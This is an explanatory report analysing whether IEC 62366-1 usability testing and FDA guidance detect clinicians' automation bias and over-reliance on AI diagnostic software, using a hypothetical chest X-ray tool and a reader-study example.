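# Whether usability testing under IEC 62366 detects automation bias in AI medical software

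## The usability standard and automation bias explained

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard that medical device manufacturers use to show that people can use their products safely. A manufacturer that follows it identifies the mistakes users could make, designs the product to make those mistakes rarer or less harmful, and tests the result with people like those who will use it. The standard applies to hardware, such as infusion pumps, and to software, including artificial intelligence (AI) programs that examine a scan or heart trace and present a finding to a clinician.

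Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, so that the user accepts its errors. A doctor who would have read an X-ray correctly on her own can misread it because an AI program displayed a wrong answer. This can happen even when the buttons, text and layout are faultless. Whether usability tests under IEC 62366-1 detect such errors depends on what the standard requires manufacturers to do and how automation bias differs from other user errors.

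### The standard and its companion documents

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, wrote the standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IEC's *Medical devices* (2015) replaced a 2007 version. It covers usability "as it relates to safety", so a slow or irritating product falls within its scope only if that could lead to harm. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) addressed 22 issues that experts had found in the text, without fundamentally changing the process. IEC gives the standard's stability date as 2026, when the responsible committee is to reconfirm, withdraw, replace or amend it.

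Manufacturers are the main users of IEC 62366. Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, count it among the standards that govern medical devices on the European market. In the United States, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) adopted the amended text word for word as a national standard. The committee listed in AAMI's *Medical devices* (2020) is largely made up of people from manufacturers and design consultancies, and includes a member from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The FDA's own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends much the same steps under partly different names.

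If a manufacturer has followed the process, IEC presumes that the product's usability is acceptable as far as safety is concerned, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. Such evidence can come from surveillance after the product goes on sale. A danger that the process misses will therefore count as acceptable until evidence from actual use turns up.

IEC 62366-1 is used alongside ISO 14971, the general standard for risk management of medical devices. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies hazards of every kind, from sharp edges to radiation, estimates the risk of each, reduces it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. IEC 62366-1 covers the part of this work that depends on what users do. The training provider Medical Device HQ explains in *What is new in the IEC 62366-1 AMD1:2020?* that usability work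 identifies risks, and that risks the manufacturer has already listed help determine which situations the usability team examines. FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, because many use errors are discovered only when someone simulates use and watches, so it prefers to rely on the severity of the possible harm.

The second companion is a guidance report, IEC TR 62366-2 (IEC, *Medical devices*, 2016). It explains methods such as interviews, expert reviews and simulations, and covers efficiency and user satisfaction as well as safety. IEC did not intend it for regulatory purposes. It contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without using a method that appears only in the report.

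### The process from first description to final file

Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lung, a condition in which air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. If the software finds signs of the condition, it draws an outline on the image with a label above it. If it finds none, it leaves the image unmarked.

The company begins with a *use specification*, which IEC says must include the medical indication, the patient population, the part of the body, the profile of the users, the environment of use and the operating principle. For the X-ray software, the users might be emergency doctors who are not radiologists, working nights in a crowded department. Since 2020, the notes to the standard have also named social features of the environment, including stress, shift length and whether the user works alone or in a team.

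Next the company identifies the features of the user interface that affect safety, and the *use errors* that could occur with them. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The scope of this definition is disputed. The term shifts blame away from the user, who may not know that an error has happened. The standard treats use errors as part of normal use, and deliberate violations such as sabotage as abnormal use, which the process can identify but does not assess or reduce.

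The manufacturer then uses the errors to identify hazards, and the hazards to develop *hazard-related use scenarios*. Each scenario describes how a sequence of tasks by a particular user in a particular setting, together with the device's response, could lead to harm. In outline, one might be that an emergency doctor opens the worklist, selects a patient, reads the result and decides whether to put in a chest drain. The manufacturer chooses how to find these scenarios. *Towards a conceptual model for the use of home healthcare medical devices* (2018) notes that neither the 2007 version of IEC 62366 nor ISO 14971 sets out a technique for identifying hazardous situations. Past accidents are a common source. *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring*, a 2026 study with anaesthesiologists, based its scenarios partly on reports from 2021 to 2023 in the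 FDA's database of device incidents. This works well for mistakes that people report, but a doctor who accepts a wrong finding without noticing won't report it.

The company then picks the scenarios for its final test. Under IEC's 2020 amendment, it may test all of them, a subset chosen by the severity of the potential harm, or a subset chosen by severity and other circumstances specific to the device and the manufacturer. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, the amendment also added the FDA's concept of a critical task to the explanatory annex. A critical task is a task within one of these scenarios where a use error could lead to significant harm.

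The company then designs the user interface. It writes a plan for evaluating the interface and a *user interface specification*, which describes the displays, controls and accompanying documents. IEC ranks three kinds of measure for reducing a risk, in order of preference: a design that is safe in itself, protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and safety information with training where appropriate. For example, a worklist that shows each patient's date of birth and photograph beside the X-ray is a measure of the first kind, while a sentence in the manual telling doctors to check the name is safety information.

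During design, the company carries out *formative evaluation*, which consists of repeated trials to find strengths, weaknesses and unforeseen use errors. These can be expert reviews, step-by-step walkthroughs or tests with users, and the company uses the findings to improve the design. When the interface is finished, the company carries out *summative evaluation* to obtain objective evidence that people can use it safely. The FDA calls the corresponding step human factors validation testing. In the ultrasound study, which took the usual form, participants performed predefined tasks in a simulated setting. The investigators observed and analysed their performance to confirm that the use errors tied to the chosen scenarios had fallen to an acceptable level. Summative tests typically have a modest number of participants.

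The company keeps all the records in the *usability engineering file*. Assessors check compliance with most of the standard's requirements by inspecting this file, so they judge the errors the company thought of and the tests it ran. The standard also allows the amount of work to vary with the complexity of the interface and the severity of the possible harm, so two companies with similar products can submit files of rather different depth.

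### Perception, cognition and action

Human factors specialists look for where a task can go wrong by dividing it into what the user has to perceive, what she has to understand and decide, and what she has to do. The standard's explanatory annex includes a model of user-device interaction that shows how these stages relate, and the guidance report lists "PCA analysis" (perception, cognition, action) among its methods. FDA describes the same interaction as a loop in which users perceive information from the device, interpret it, decide, and act on the controls, and the device responds with feedback that may start another round.

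For the X-ray software, the analysis runs roughly as follows. The doctor has to see the patient's name, the image and the label (perception). She has to understand that the label gives a suspected finding, which the software derived from this image alone, and weigh it against what she sees in the image and knows about the patient (cognition). Then she has to record a diagnosis and order treatment (action). At each stage, the analyst asks what could fail and which feature of the interface would make the failure more likely.

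The division is useful because it separates errors that look the same from outside. The guidance report gives the example of a user who disregards a warning symbol and lets a portable device run out of battery. The explanation given is that the symbol did not attract enough attention, which is a failure of perception that a more prominent symbol would fix. Strigini and Gadala suggest instead that the user saw the symbol but had learned from earlier false warnings to ignore it. A more prominent symbol would not fix this failure of cognition and could make it worse.

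An observer can watch a user's actions directly and can often tell from her gaze or remarks whether she has seen something, but how she interprets it is harder to observe. One technique in the IEC guidance report is the knowledge task study, in which the investigator questions users to learn whether they understand the important information in the interface. A doctor can correctly answer that the software can be wrong and still defer to it an hour later while seeing a patient.

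### Automation bias, trust and reliance

The term automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots worked with automated cockpit aids, and used the term for errors people make when they rely on the aid instead of looking for information themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, quoted by Strigini and Gadala, calls the related problem of complacency "a major concern with automation".

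Automation bias appears as two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the user follows wrong advice from the system. In an *omission error*, the user fails to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it. Both are cases of *over-reliance*, which means acting on a wrong output when the user's own judgement or other available information would have served better. Strigini and Gadala define automation bias as certain human errors becoming more likely, or new ones arising, through the use of automated devices. The two definitions are compatible, but theirs also points to the need for a comparison, since showing that an error became more likely requires knowing how often people make it without the device. They cite an estimate that a subset of such phenomena affected as much as 6 to 11 per cent of user decisions, though this figure must depend heavily on the device and how often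 it errs.

*Trust* is an attitude towards the system, and *reliance* is what the user does. They often go together, but a doctor who distrusts the software may follow it at the end of a long shift because checking takes effort, and one who trusts it may check every image because her hospital requires it. Trust also changes with experience. Strigini and Gadala give the example of software that marks possible tumours on mammograms. A user may be sceptical at first and come to trust it after it finds masses that are difficult to see, but a single error may then reverse that trust.

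The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A doctor who rejects every output avoids commission errors but loses all the software's benefit, including its detection of collapsed lungs that she would have missed. A low rate of agreement with the software therefore does not by itself show that its use is safe. Strigini and Gadala note that people adapt to reliable automation in ways that can be defended as rational because they save time or effort, so over-reliance is not simply laziness. They also note that a device may lower risk overall while shifting some of it to other kinds of situation, and possibly to other kinds of patient.

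*Complacency* is a failure to monitor. The user relies on the system to watch for danger and does not intervene when she should. Complacency overlaps with automation bias in omission errors, where a user who has stopped looking misses problems the system does not flag. But a user can make a commission error while paying full attention, for example by deciding that the software is probably right despite contrary evidence on the X-ray.

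*Deskilling*, the loss of a person's unaided ability through lack of practice, develops more slowly than automation bias and shows when the software is switched off. Automation bias can affect an expert whose skills are intact, even on her first day with the product. The two can reinforce each other, since a doctor who has become worse at reading X-rays is less able to catch a wrong output. Deskilling also makes over-reliance harder to identify, because once a doctor's judgement is no better than the software's, one can no longer say she would have done better to trust her own.

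### Three mistakes with the X-ray software

In an ordinary use error, a doctor might click on the wrong row of the worklist when two men with the same surname have had chest X-rays ten minutes apart. She opens the other man's result, sees a correctly marked collapsed lung and orders a chest drain for a patient who does not need one. The perception, cognition and action analysis easily explains this as a failure of perception, if she did not see the first name in small grey type, or of action, if her hand slipped between two narrow rows. A tester can detect the error without medical knowledge by comparing the patient named in the script with the one opened on the screen. The company then enlarges the type, spaces out the rows and tests again.

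In the second case the doctor opens the right result. A fold of skin has produced a line on the image that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung, and the software has outlined it and attached its label. Without the label, she would have noticed the lung's blood vessels continuing past the line, which suggests that the lung is not collapsed there. With the label in view, she accepts the finding and puts in a drain. This is a commission error. She gave the label too much weight, though she perceived everything the interface displayed and carried out her decision without a slip.

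The third patient has a small pocket of air at the top of one lung, but the software misses it and leaves the image unmarked. The doctor normally examines the tops of the lungs with some care, but this time only glances at them and sends the patient home. This is an omission error, and it leaves even less to observe, because the software displayed no mark and the doctor did nothing unusual.

A tester who watched only how the participants operated the software would have recorded the second and third sessions as successes. A tester who also knew the correct diagnoses would see that both doctors were wrong but could not be sure why, because some doctors miss a small collapsed lung even without software. If the software had been right about both patients, a doctor who checked its output would have behaved the same as one who simply followed it. When a doctor operates the software exactly as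 its makers intended and reaches the wrong diagnosis, how can a tester tell whether the software misled her? And would the test have included a wrong output for her to follow?

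## Whether the standard's text covers over-reliance

A manufacturer testing under the standard looks for use errors, so it will look for over-reliance only if it regards over-reliance as a use error or a cause of one. IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), the standard itself, defines 29 terms, and neither automation bias nor over-reliance is among them. The manufacturer therefore has to work from more general terms, some of which can reasonably be read in more than one way.

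### Use error and the meaning of "result"

A use error must lead to a result that differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The doctor who put in a drain because the software had outlined a fold of skin made a use error, because the manufacturer did not intend the drain and she did not expect it to be unnecessary. So did the doctor who sent home the patient with the unmarked pocket of air, since the definition includes inaction. It does not require either doctor to realise her mistake. On a plain reading, then, commission errors and omission errors are both use errors.

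A note in the standard to the term "correct use", which means normal use without a use error, makes the word "result" less clear. Under that note, a departure from the instructions is a use error only if it leads to a *device response* that the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The doctor's drain does not change the software's response, because the outline was on the screen before she acted. A manufacturer who followed this note strictly could conclude that neither doctor made a use error.

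The explanatory annex supports the broader reading. In it, IEC describes two routes from a use error to a dangerous situation. In the first, the user gives the device a wrong input and the device produces a harmful output. In the second, the user acts on the patient, or fails to act, because of information from the device, and the error happens away from the device's controls. For example, someone confuses left and right on a CT image and starts treating the wrong side, or a patient misreads a glucose meter, takes insulin instead of sugar and falls into a coma. The unnecessary chest drain also follows the second route. But neither of IEC's examples involves over-reliance on AI, in which the user correctly reads a wrong output, because in both the device was right and the user misread it.

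The annex also places use errors at the stage of action. IEC regards mistakes of perception and cognition as causes of use errors, so giving the label too much weight is the cause and putting in the drain is the error. After the final test, the manufacturer has to find the root cause of each use error that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the software was right throughout the test, a doctor who followed it without looking at any of the images made no use error, and the manufacturer does not have to investigate how she reached her answers. Her behaviour would not be a "close call" either, the term in IEC's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2016) for a user who almost makes a use error but recovers in time.

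### Whether a wrong output is a malfunction

IEC adds in another note that a device malfunction that causes an unexpected result is not a use error. The 2020 amendment left this note unchanged. A manufacturer could use it to argue that the software malfunctioned when it outlined a fold of skin, and that the unnecessary drain was therefore a device failure rather than a use error.

"Malfunction" is not among the 29 definitions either. In ordinary engineering usage, it means that a product has departed from its specification. The X-ray software would malfunction if it crashed or put one patient's outline on another patient's image. But if the company states that the software finds 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs, missing one of the other ten is a mistake within its specification. On this view, most AI mistakes are not malfunctions, and the note does not apply to them. Even if they were, the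 note would exclude only the malfunction. The doctor's failure to notice it is a separate event that still fits the definition of a use error.

A note to "hazard-related use scenario" is a greater obstacle. In it, IEC states that such a scenario is not related to a device failure unless a use error caused the failure. The final test draws on these scenarios, so a company that regards the false outline as a device failure can leave the whole skin-fold case, including the doctor's response to the outline, off its list and never test it. IEC classes notes as informative, so the company may still include the case, but it can cite the note as a respectable reason for leaving it out.

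If "failure" includes any wrong answer, the event is a device failure, a clinical misjudgement and a use error at once. The software drew the outline in the wrong place, and the outline led the doctor to misjudge the image. The label matters mainly because it determines who deals with the problem. The company's data scientists would try to reduce the number of false outlines. The hospital would look at the doctor's training. Only the usability team would ask how doctors respond to the false outlines that remain, and it might assume that one of the others was handling the problem.

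### The exclusion of clinical decision-making

IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2007), the first edition of the standard, excluded from its scope "clinical decision-making" related to using a device. Read broadly, this would put most over-reliance on diagnostic software outside the standard, because accepting a finding is a clinical decision. IEC dropped the sentence from the scope clause in 2015 and did not restore it in 2020, but almost the same sentence appears in the explanatory annex to the 2015 edition.

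According to the annex, the exclusion refers to the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, which requires someone to balance the remaining risks against the expected benefits. Sometimes only a practitioner who knows the patient's state of health can do this. ISO (2019) has a similar exclusion in the risk management standard ISO 14971, for decisions on the use of a device "in the context of any particular clinical procedure". With the X-ray software, the excluded decision would be whether to run it on this patient's image. A doctor who is looking at the outline is past that decision and is now deciding what to do about the patient.

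IEC's examples of use errors also count against the broad reading. Choosing which side of a patient to treat is a treatment decision, and so is choosing insulin over sugar. If the exclusion covered every such decision made with a device's help, IEC could not have listed these as use errors in the same annex. The annex is informative in any case, so it cannot narrow the standard's scope. The exclusion is therefore not a binding rule, and as an explanation it concerns a different decision. A manufacturer could still misuse it by quoting the first sentence alone and calling the skin-fold case a matter of medical judgement.

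### Deliberate disregard of the instructions

A manual might tell doctors to examine the whole image before they look at the software's result, but a doctor with 30 patients waiting might knowingly ignore this and look only at the areas the software has outlined. The standard defines abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. This includes conscious disregard of safety information, provided the manufacturer has shown that users can perceive and understand it. The standard's process does not address the risks of abnormal use, so a sentence in the manual could turn over-reliance from a risk the company must control into a violation by the doctor.

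The second half of the definition should prevent this, because the company could hide the outline until the doctor has recorded her own reading, so her shortcut is not beyond reasonable control through the interface. But in the annex, IEC recommends a simpler criterion that omits this condition. An action is classed as abnormal use if an interview after the usability test establishes that the participant understood the appropriate use and consciously decided against it. Strigini and Gadala object, giving the example of a clinician who finds a monitor's alarms dangerously distracting and widens the alarm limits to reduce them. Her decision is conscious and perhaps meant to protect patients, yet the manufacturer could have dealt with the cause by reducing the rate of false alarms. They are right that the interview criterion would excuse the manufacturer too easily.

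The interview is also poorly suited to detecting automation bias. If the participant did not know the appropriate use, IEC infers that the documentation or training is probably inadequate. But a typical over-reliant doctor knows she should check the image and thinks she has. Her mistake still counts as use error under the definitions, because IEC notes that an intended but erroneous action is a type of use error unless it is abnormal use. A tester who relied on the interview question alone could easily overlook this.

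A trade article, Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating*, identifies a related gap in how the 2015 text treats deliberate use that departs from normal use but that the manufacturer could have foreseen and reasonably controlled. In the 2020 amendment, IEC added a diagram relating the standard's types of use to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the term in ISO 14971, so the committee evidently saw that this boundary needed explaining.

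### Usability as a characteristic of the interface

IEC defines usability as a "characteristic of the user interface" that makes the device easier to use and so lets people work effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. The interface includes everything the user interacts with, even the manual, so it includes the outline, the wording of the label and when they appear. If a thick red line makes a weak suspicion look like a certainty, the interface causes the resulting over-reliance, and the standard clearly covers it.

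Over-reliance also has causes outside the user interface. If two versions of the X-ray software had identical screens, but one was wrong about every tenth patient and the other about every thousandth, doctors would probably check the second version less. Workload and experience also affect how closely they check. Since the manufacturer has to identify use errors that are "related to the user interface", it could argue that it isn't responsible for habits doctors form because the algorithm is usually right.

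Making the software easier to use can also increase over-reliance. A button that copies the finding into the patient's report improves efficiency by saving time, but it also removes a moment when the doctor might have looked at the image again. IEC 62366 allows for this in principle, in a note that all aspects of usability can either increase or decrease safety. It also notes that use errors can result from a mismatch between the characteristics of the user, the interface, the task or the environment, which is a much wider set of causes than its definition of usability suggests.

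### Strigini and Gadala's critique

Strigini and Gadala reviewed a group of standards that includes IEC 62366 and the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8. In the annex to IEC 62366-1, IEC writes that use errors are much more often the direct result of poor interface design than of carelessness. Strigini and Gadala welcome the move away from blaming users, but they think it shifts the blame to interface designers. Their main worry is that designers may then focus on the interface and neglect other causes of error, such as the accuracy of the algorithm, the user's experience with the device, and the way these interact.

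A table in IEC's guidance report gives an example in which someone has set a heart-rate monitor's upper alarm limit too high. The patient's heart rate rises dangerously, but no alarm sounds, and the users do not look at the display because they are "over-reliant on the alarm system". This is an omission error, and IEC's experts evidently recognised it as one kind of over-reliance. However, the design shortcoming they give is that the monitor does not continuously display the alarm limits. The implied remedy is to display them, but users who have stopped looking at the display will not see them.

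Strigini and Gadala suggest that the user may have chosen the limit through inexperience or to reduce distracting alarms. They want designers to reconsider the default limits and how far users can change them. This addresses the badly set limit better than IEC's remedy does, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked at the display.

The table lists errors that interface shortcomings cause, so it would not be expected to include other causes. The guidance report has a separate table of root causes, and Strigini and Gadala acknowledge that other parts of the report mention causes outside the interface. An interface remedy can also work whatever the cause of the error. In another of the table's examples, a user ignores a label that tells her to disconnect the patient's tube before she turns the device off. She may be tired, or used to other devices that require the opposite order, but a step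 that makes her confirm the disconnection helps in either case. Strigini and Gadala have no data on how designers read the standards, and they call for sociological research to find out. Their claim that the focus on the interface draws attention away from other causes is therefore a plausible hypothesis, which the heart-rate example illustrates but cannot prove.

Their objection about trade-offs applies readily to AI. The alarm standard advises designers to minimise both false alarms and missed ones, although reducing one usually increases the other. If the company lowers the threshold at which the X-ray software draws an outline, the software will catch more small pockets of air but also outline more folds of skin. Doctors may then learn to ignore the outlines. Strigini and Gadala report that designers have made alarms more sensitive and then found that users' decisions became less sensitive.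 Giving users more information can also cause problems. A good explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Users who learn how often a device is right may agree with it at about that rate, which can lower overall performance.

But the sentence they criticise is in the alarm standard. They acknowledge that IEC's guidance on IEC 62366-1 discusses some other trade-offs, such as a faster procedure that can speed up urgent treatment but may omit a critical confirmation. The fair complaint about IEC 62366-1 itself is that it leaves manufacturers to work out that a smoother interface may weaken checking.

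The third part of the critique concerns IEC's definition of an "alarm condition" as the state of an alarm system when it *has determined* that a hazardous situation exists. A note adds that an alarm condition can be missed. Strigini and Gadala point out that this contradicts the definition, because if the system has not detected the danger, there is no alarm condition to miss. IEC repeats both the definition and the note in the guidance report. A team working on the X-ray software could make the same slip by listing each finding the software displays and analysing how doctors respond to it. The missed pocket of air produces no finding, so it would not be on the list. Strigini and Gadala concede that an experienced designer in a company that cares about safety may not be confused by such wording. The problem is still real, and it matches the difficulty over "failure" in the note on hazard-related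 use scenarios.

### The case for a technology-neutral process

A defender of the standard can reply that IEC left out automation bias, like infusion pumps and scanners, because the process has to work for all medical devices. IEC's proposal for a third part of the series, which would give guidance on applying usability engineering to medical devices that use artificial intelligence, calls the standard "technology-agnostic", though it also describes usability challenges unique to AI. The defender can add that a list of psychological tendencies would go out of date, and that manufacturers might treat it as complete. Strigini and Gadala themselves accept that researchers disagree about how to deal with many of these problems, and that standards of over 100 pages are already hard to use.

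The defender can also point out that the standard's definition of use error covers inaction and errors the user does not notice. The model in the annex includes cognition, and IEC explains that a usable interface makes it easier for users to decide based on the information it presents. A competent team that applied this model to the X-ray software would ask what happens when the doctor interprets a false outline as true.

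The manufacturer must also explain how the conditions of a usability test adequately represent the actual conditions of use. This is probably the defender's best argument. If the software is sometimes wrong in a hospital, a test in which it is always right does not represent actual use. But a manufacturer could reply that IEC's examples of such conditions are things like noise, lighting and stress. It could simulate a realistic emergency department, with telephones ringing and patients waiting, and still show participants only correct outputs.

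Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, argue that general principles are not enough and call for specific standards that address automation bias, complacency and deskilling. They count IEC 62366-1 among frameworks that are often generic and mostly predate medical AI, and say that AI software affects clinicians' decisions in ways that earlier devices did not. This last claim is only partly convincing, since the heart-rate alarm shows the same kind of over-reliance without any AI. If anything, that makes the standard's omission harder to excuse, because the problem was already familiar when IEC wrote the text.

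The standard's neutral wording is broad enough to include over-reliance, and a team that already has automation bias in mind can consider it at nearly every step. But the general process gives little help to a team that has not thought of it, and the notes on device failure and the interview test may lead that team away from it.

### What the text permits and what it requires

In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a permissible way to comply. The steps from identifying interface-related use errors to testing the selected scenarios are "shall" clauses, but none specifies testing with a wrong device output or comparing the results with those of users working unaided.

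Suppose two companies sell identical X-ray software. The first lists "doctor follows a false outline" and "doctor misses an unmarked collapse" as use errors. It writes a scenario for each, selects both because the harm could be severe, and shows participants some images on which the software is wrong, all of which the standard allows.

The second company lists opening the wrong patient's image, misreading the label and overlooking a notification. It treats false outlines as a question of the algorithm's accuracy, which it measures separately on stored images. It adds a warning to the manual that the software can be wrong, and confirms that doctors understand it. Then it runs its final test using only correct outputs, and every participant succeeds.

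An assessor could object that following a false outline is an obvious use error and that the second company should have identified it. The standard's definitions favor the assessor. But the company could cite the note on device failure, and no clause explicitly requires the test to include even one wrong output. The standard permits the first company's test, but a requirement for such a test can only be inferred from the general duty to identify use errors. A company can dispute that inference while accepting every explicit requirement in the text.

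The second company would lose this defence if its own data showed over-reliance. When a manufacturer discovers new use errors while analysing the final test, IEC 62366 requires it to repeat the relevant steps of the process. If the software had outlined a fold of skin during the test and a participant had ordered a drain, the company would have had to investigate. This could not happen because the company chose images on which the software was right.

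## What regulators ask manufacturers to show about over-reliance

A regulator can ask for evidence that the standard leaves optional. The second company, which tested its X-ray software only on images where the software was right, might comply with IEC 62366-1 and still have to explain to a reviewer what doctors do when the software is wrong. Authorities in the United States and the European Union have addressed over-reliance in documents that differ greatly in legal force, and international bodies have added guidance. None of these texts requires a manufacturer to measure over-reliance. Some call for studies that would provide the data to calculate it, while others call only for the manufacturer to consider the risk.

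### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when seeking permission to sell a device that contains AI. In it, the FDA uses "bias" to mean a fault in the model, such as a tendency to misread images from one make of scanner or from patients of one ethnic group. The term "automation bias" does not appear, and "overreliance" appears once, in a sample document at the back.

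The FDA treats over-reliance mainly as an information problem. In the section on risk assessment, it asks manufacturers to consider what could happen if users misunderstand, misuse or lack the information they need to interpret an output. For example, a doctor may not know that the X-ray software performs poorly on small pockets of air, or may be unable to tell that it has stopped working properly. This approach covers a doctor who follows a false outline because nobody told her how often outlines are false, but it fits less well if she knows the error rate and follows the outline anyway.

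In the same section, the FDA quotes its 1996 rule on manufacturing practice, which says that manufacturers should calculate risks, including those from user error, in both normal and fault conditions. This helps with a weakness in IEC 62366-1, a note that gives companies a reason to leave device failures out of their use scenarios. A company that classes the false outline as a fault would still have to consider what a doctor might do wrong during the fault. But the passage concerns risk analysis, which the company can do without watching any doctors respond to a false outline.

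In an appendix on transparency, the FDA also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not control that risk adequately. It adds that displays meant to explain a model's output can significantly mislead users if the manufacturer has not designed them well and tested them with intended users. A reviewer who followed this advice would consider the sentence in the second company's manual weak evidence that the company had controlled the risk.

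All of it is advisory. The FDA marks the draft "Not for Implementation" and says "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. The agency had not finalised the draft by spring 2026. Its agenda of planned guidance puts the draft on the lower-priority B-list, along with a guidance on the human factors information that manufacturers submit. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, told an industry conference that the centre still planned to finish the draft.

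### The human-AI team

In its section on validation, the FDA distinguishes performance validation, which shows how accurate the device is, from human factors validation, which shows whether people can use it safely. For a device that assists a person, the FDA says the manufacturer may need to assess the "human-AI team" rather than the accuracy of the model by itself, testing whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. For software that helps clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence typically comes from a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the software.

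Reader studies are the nearest the FDA comes to asking for a measurement of over-reliance, because they compare readers' performance with and without the software, which usability tests usually don't. A company can still miss over-reliance in a reader study, depending on how it analyses the results.

Suppose the X-ray company collects 100 images of collapsed lungs, of which its software marks 90 and misses 10. Without the software, the average doctor finds 74 of the marked cases and 6 of the unmarked ones, or 80 in total. With the software, she finds 86 of the marked cases and 2 of the unmarked ones, or 88 in total. The company can truthfully report that the software raises detection from 80 to 88 per cent, but the doctor now finds four fewer of the cases the software missed, and those four extra misses are omission errors.

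| Images of collapsed lung | Doctor alone | Doctor with software |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the software marks | 74 found | 86 found |
| 10 that the software misses | 6 found | 2 found |
| All 100 | 80 found | 88 found |

A company could check for over-reliance without a new study by sorting its existing results by whether the software was right. The FDA asks for results by subgroup, and lists the patient's sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease variables, the clinical site, the equipment and, where relevant, the user's skill. It does not list cases in which the software was wrong. A company could include these under "other relevant confounding factors", but a reviewer who wanted the figure would probably have to ask for it.

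The total is a defensible measure for deciding whether to allow the product, since eight more patients in a hundred get a correct diagnosis. The four lost cases still matter, because a change in the interface might recover some of them without giving up the gain.

### Appendix D and the clinical feasibility study

Under the draft, every device that needs an application to the FDA should have some human factors evaluation. If a manufacturer finds a critical task, the FDA refers the manufacturer to the 2016 human factors guidance and its validation test. The X-ray software almost certainly has a critical task, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Appendix D is mainly about devices without critical tasks. One might be a program that measures the width of the heart on routine X-rays, where a wrong figure would lead at worst to an unnecessary repeat scan.

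For these devices, the manufacturer may choose to submit a usability evaluation as evidence that it has controlled a risk. The FDA says the evaluation should show that users can find, understand and apply the important information about the device and its output. The manufacturer should set the protocol and analysis plan in advance and justify its method. The 2016 guidance concentrates on serious harm, but under Appendix D manufacturers may need to address any potential risk from misuse, including misinterpretation.

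The FDA's reasons for this advice nearly describe automation bias. Some models are too complex for anyone to explain fully, so users may be unable to check easily and independently whether a recommendation is appropriate. The FDA expects checking to be harder when users have little training in interpreting model outputs or must act urgently. Both conditions would apply to an emergency doctor using the X-ray software at night, although the company would have to follow the stricter 2016 process because the software involves a critical task.

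"Apply" is the hardest of the three verbs to demonstrate. A company can show that doctors find and understand a limitation by asking them to locate it in the manual and explain it. To show that they apply it, the company has to give them a decision in which the limitation matters. If the manual says that the X-ray software often misses air at the top of the lung, the natural test is to show doctors an image with a pocket of air there that the software has not outlined, and see whether they look for it. This would be a seeded wrong output, an error the tester plants on purpose. But the FDA does not mention planting errors, and a company could argue that a written question about a hypothetical patient is enough.

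For more complex devices with several risk controls in sequence, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study. Clinicians would use the device in practice, and the manufacturer would assess in detail how they interpreted the AI outputs and what they did. This would distinguish doctors who checked the outline from those who simply accepted it.

But to count over-reliance, the investigators would also need to establish what was wrong with each patient, and the software would have to make enough mistakes during the study. If the software is wrong about one patient in 20, a study of 60 patients will contain about three errors. Investigators cannot ethically add more by showing false outlines to doctors treating real patients, at least not without safeguards that would change how the doctors behave. The FDA offers the study as one possible approach and does not ask for a rate of over-reliance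 from it.

At the end of the draft, the FDA gives an example of a finished public summary, for invented software that screens heart traces for "Disease X". In it, the agency notes that gaps in information "may lead to overreliance on the device output for follow-up", and lists clinical validation, software testing, human factors testing and labelling as controls.

The FDA's sample summary gives detailed figures on the software's accuracy. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the software correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136, so about 45 per cent of its positive results are false. It also misses 32 patients. A false alarm leads to further clinical evaluation, but a clinician who trusts a negative result may never look further. The summary has no figure for how often clinicians do this, only a statement that the company carried out human factors testing and provided the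 documentation. A manufacturer that copied the sample would therefore list over-reliance as a risk without publishing any measurement of it.

### Decision support software outside the device rules

These recommendations apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from that category. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs are excluded.

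A program has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse a medical image or signal, and it must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* summarises the other two. The third is that the program supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and the fourth is that it enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she is not intended to rely primarily on it. The X-ray software fails the first criterion because it analyses images, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) confirms that such tools remain devices.

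The FDA added automation bias to this guidance in 2022. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency thought this bias was more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. The FDA discussed it under the third criterion, where a high level of automation or an urgent decision could mean that the software does more than support the professional.

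Lawyers' accounts of the 2026 revision seem to conflict. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed the discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the agency moved its reference to automation bias to the fourth criterion.

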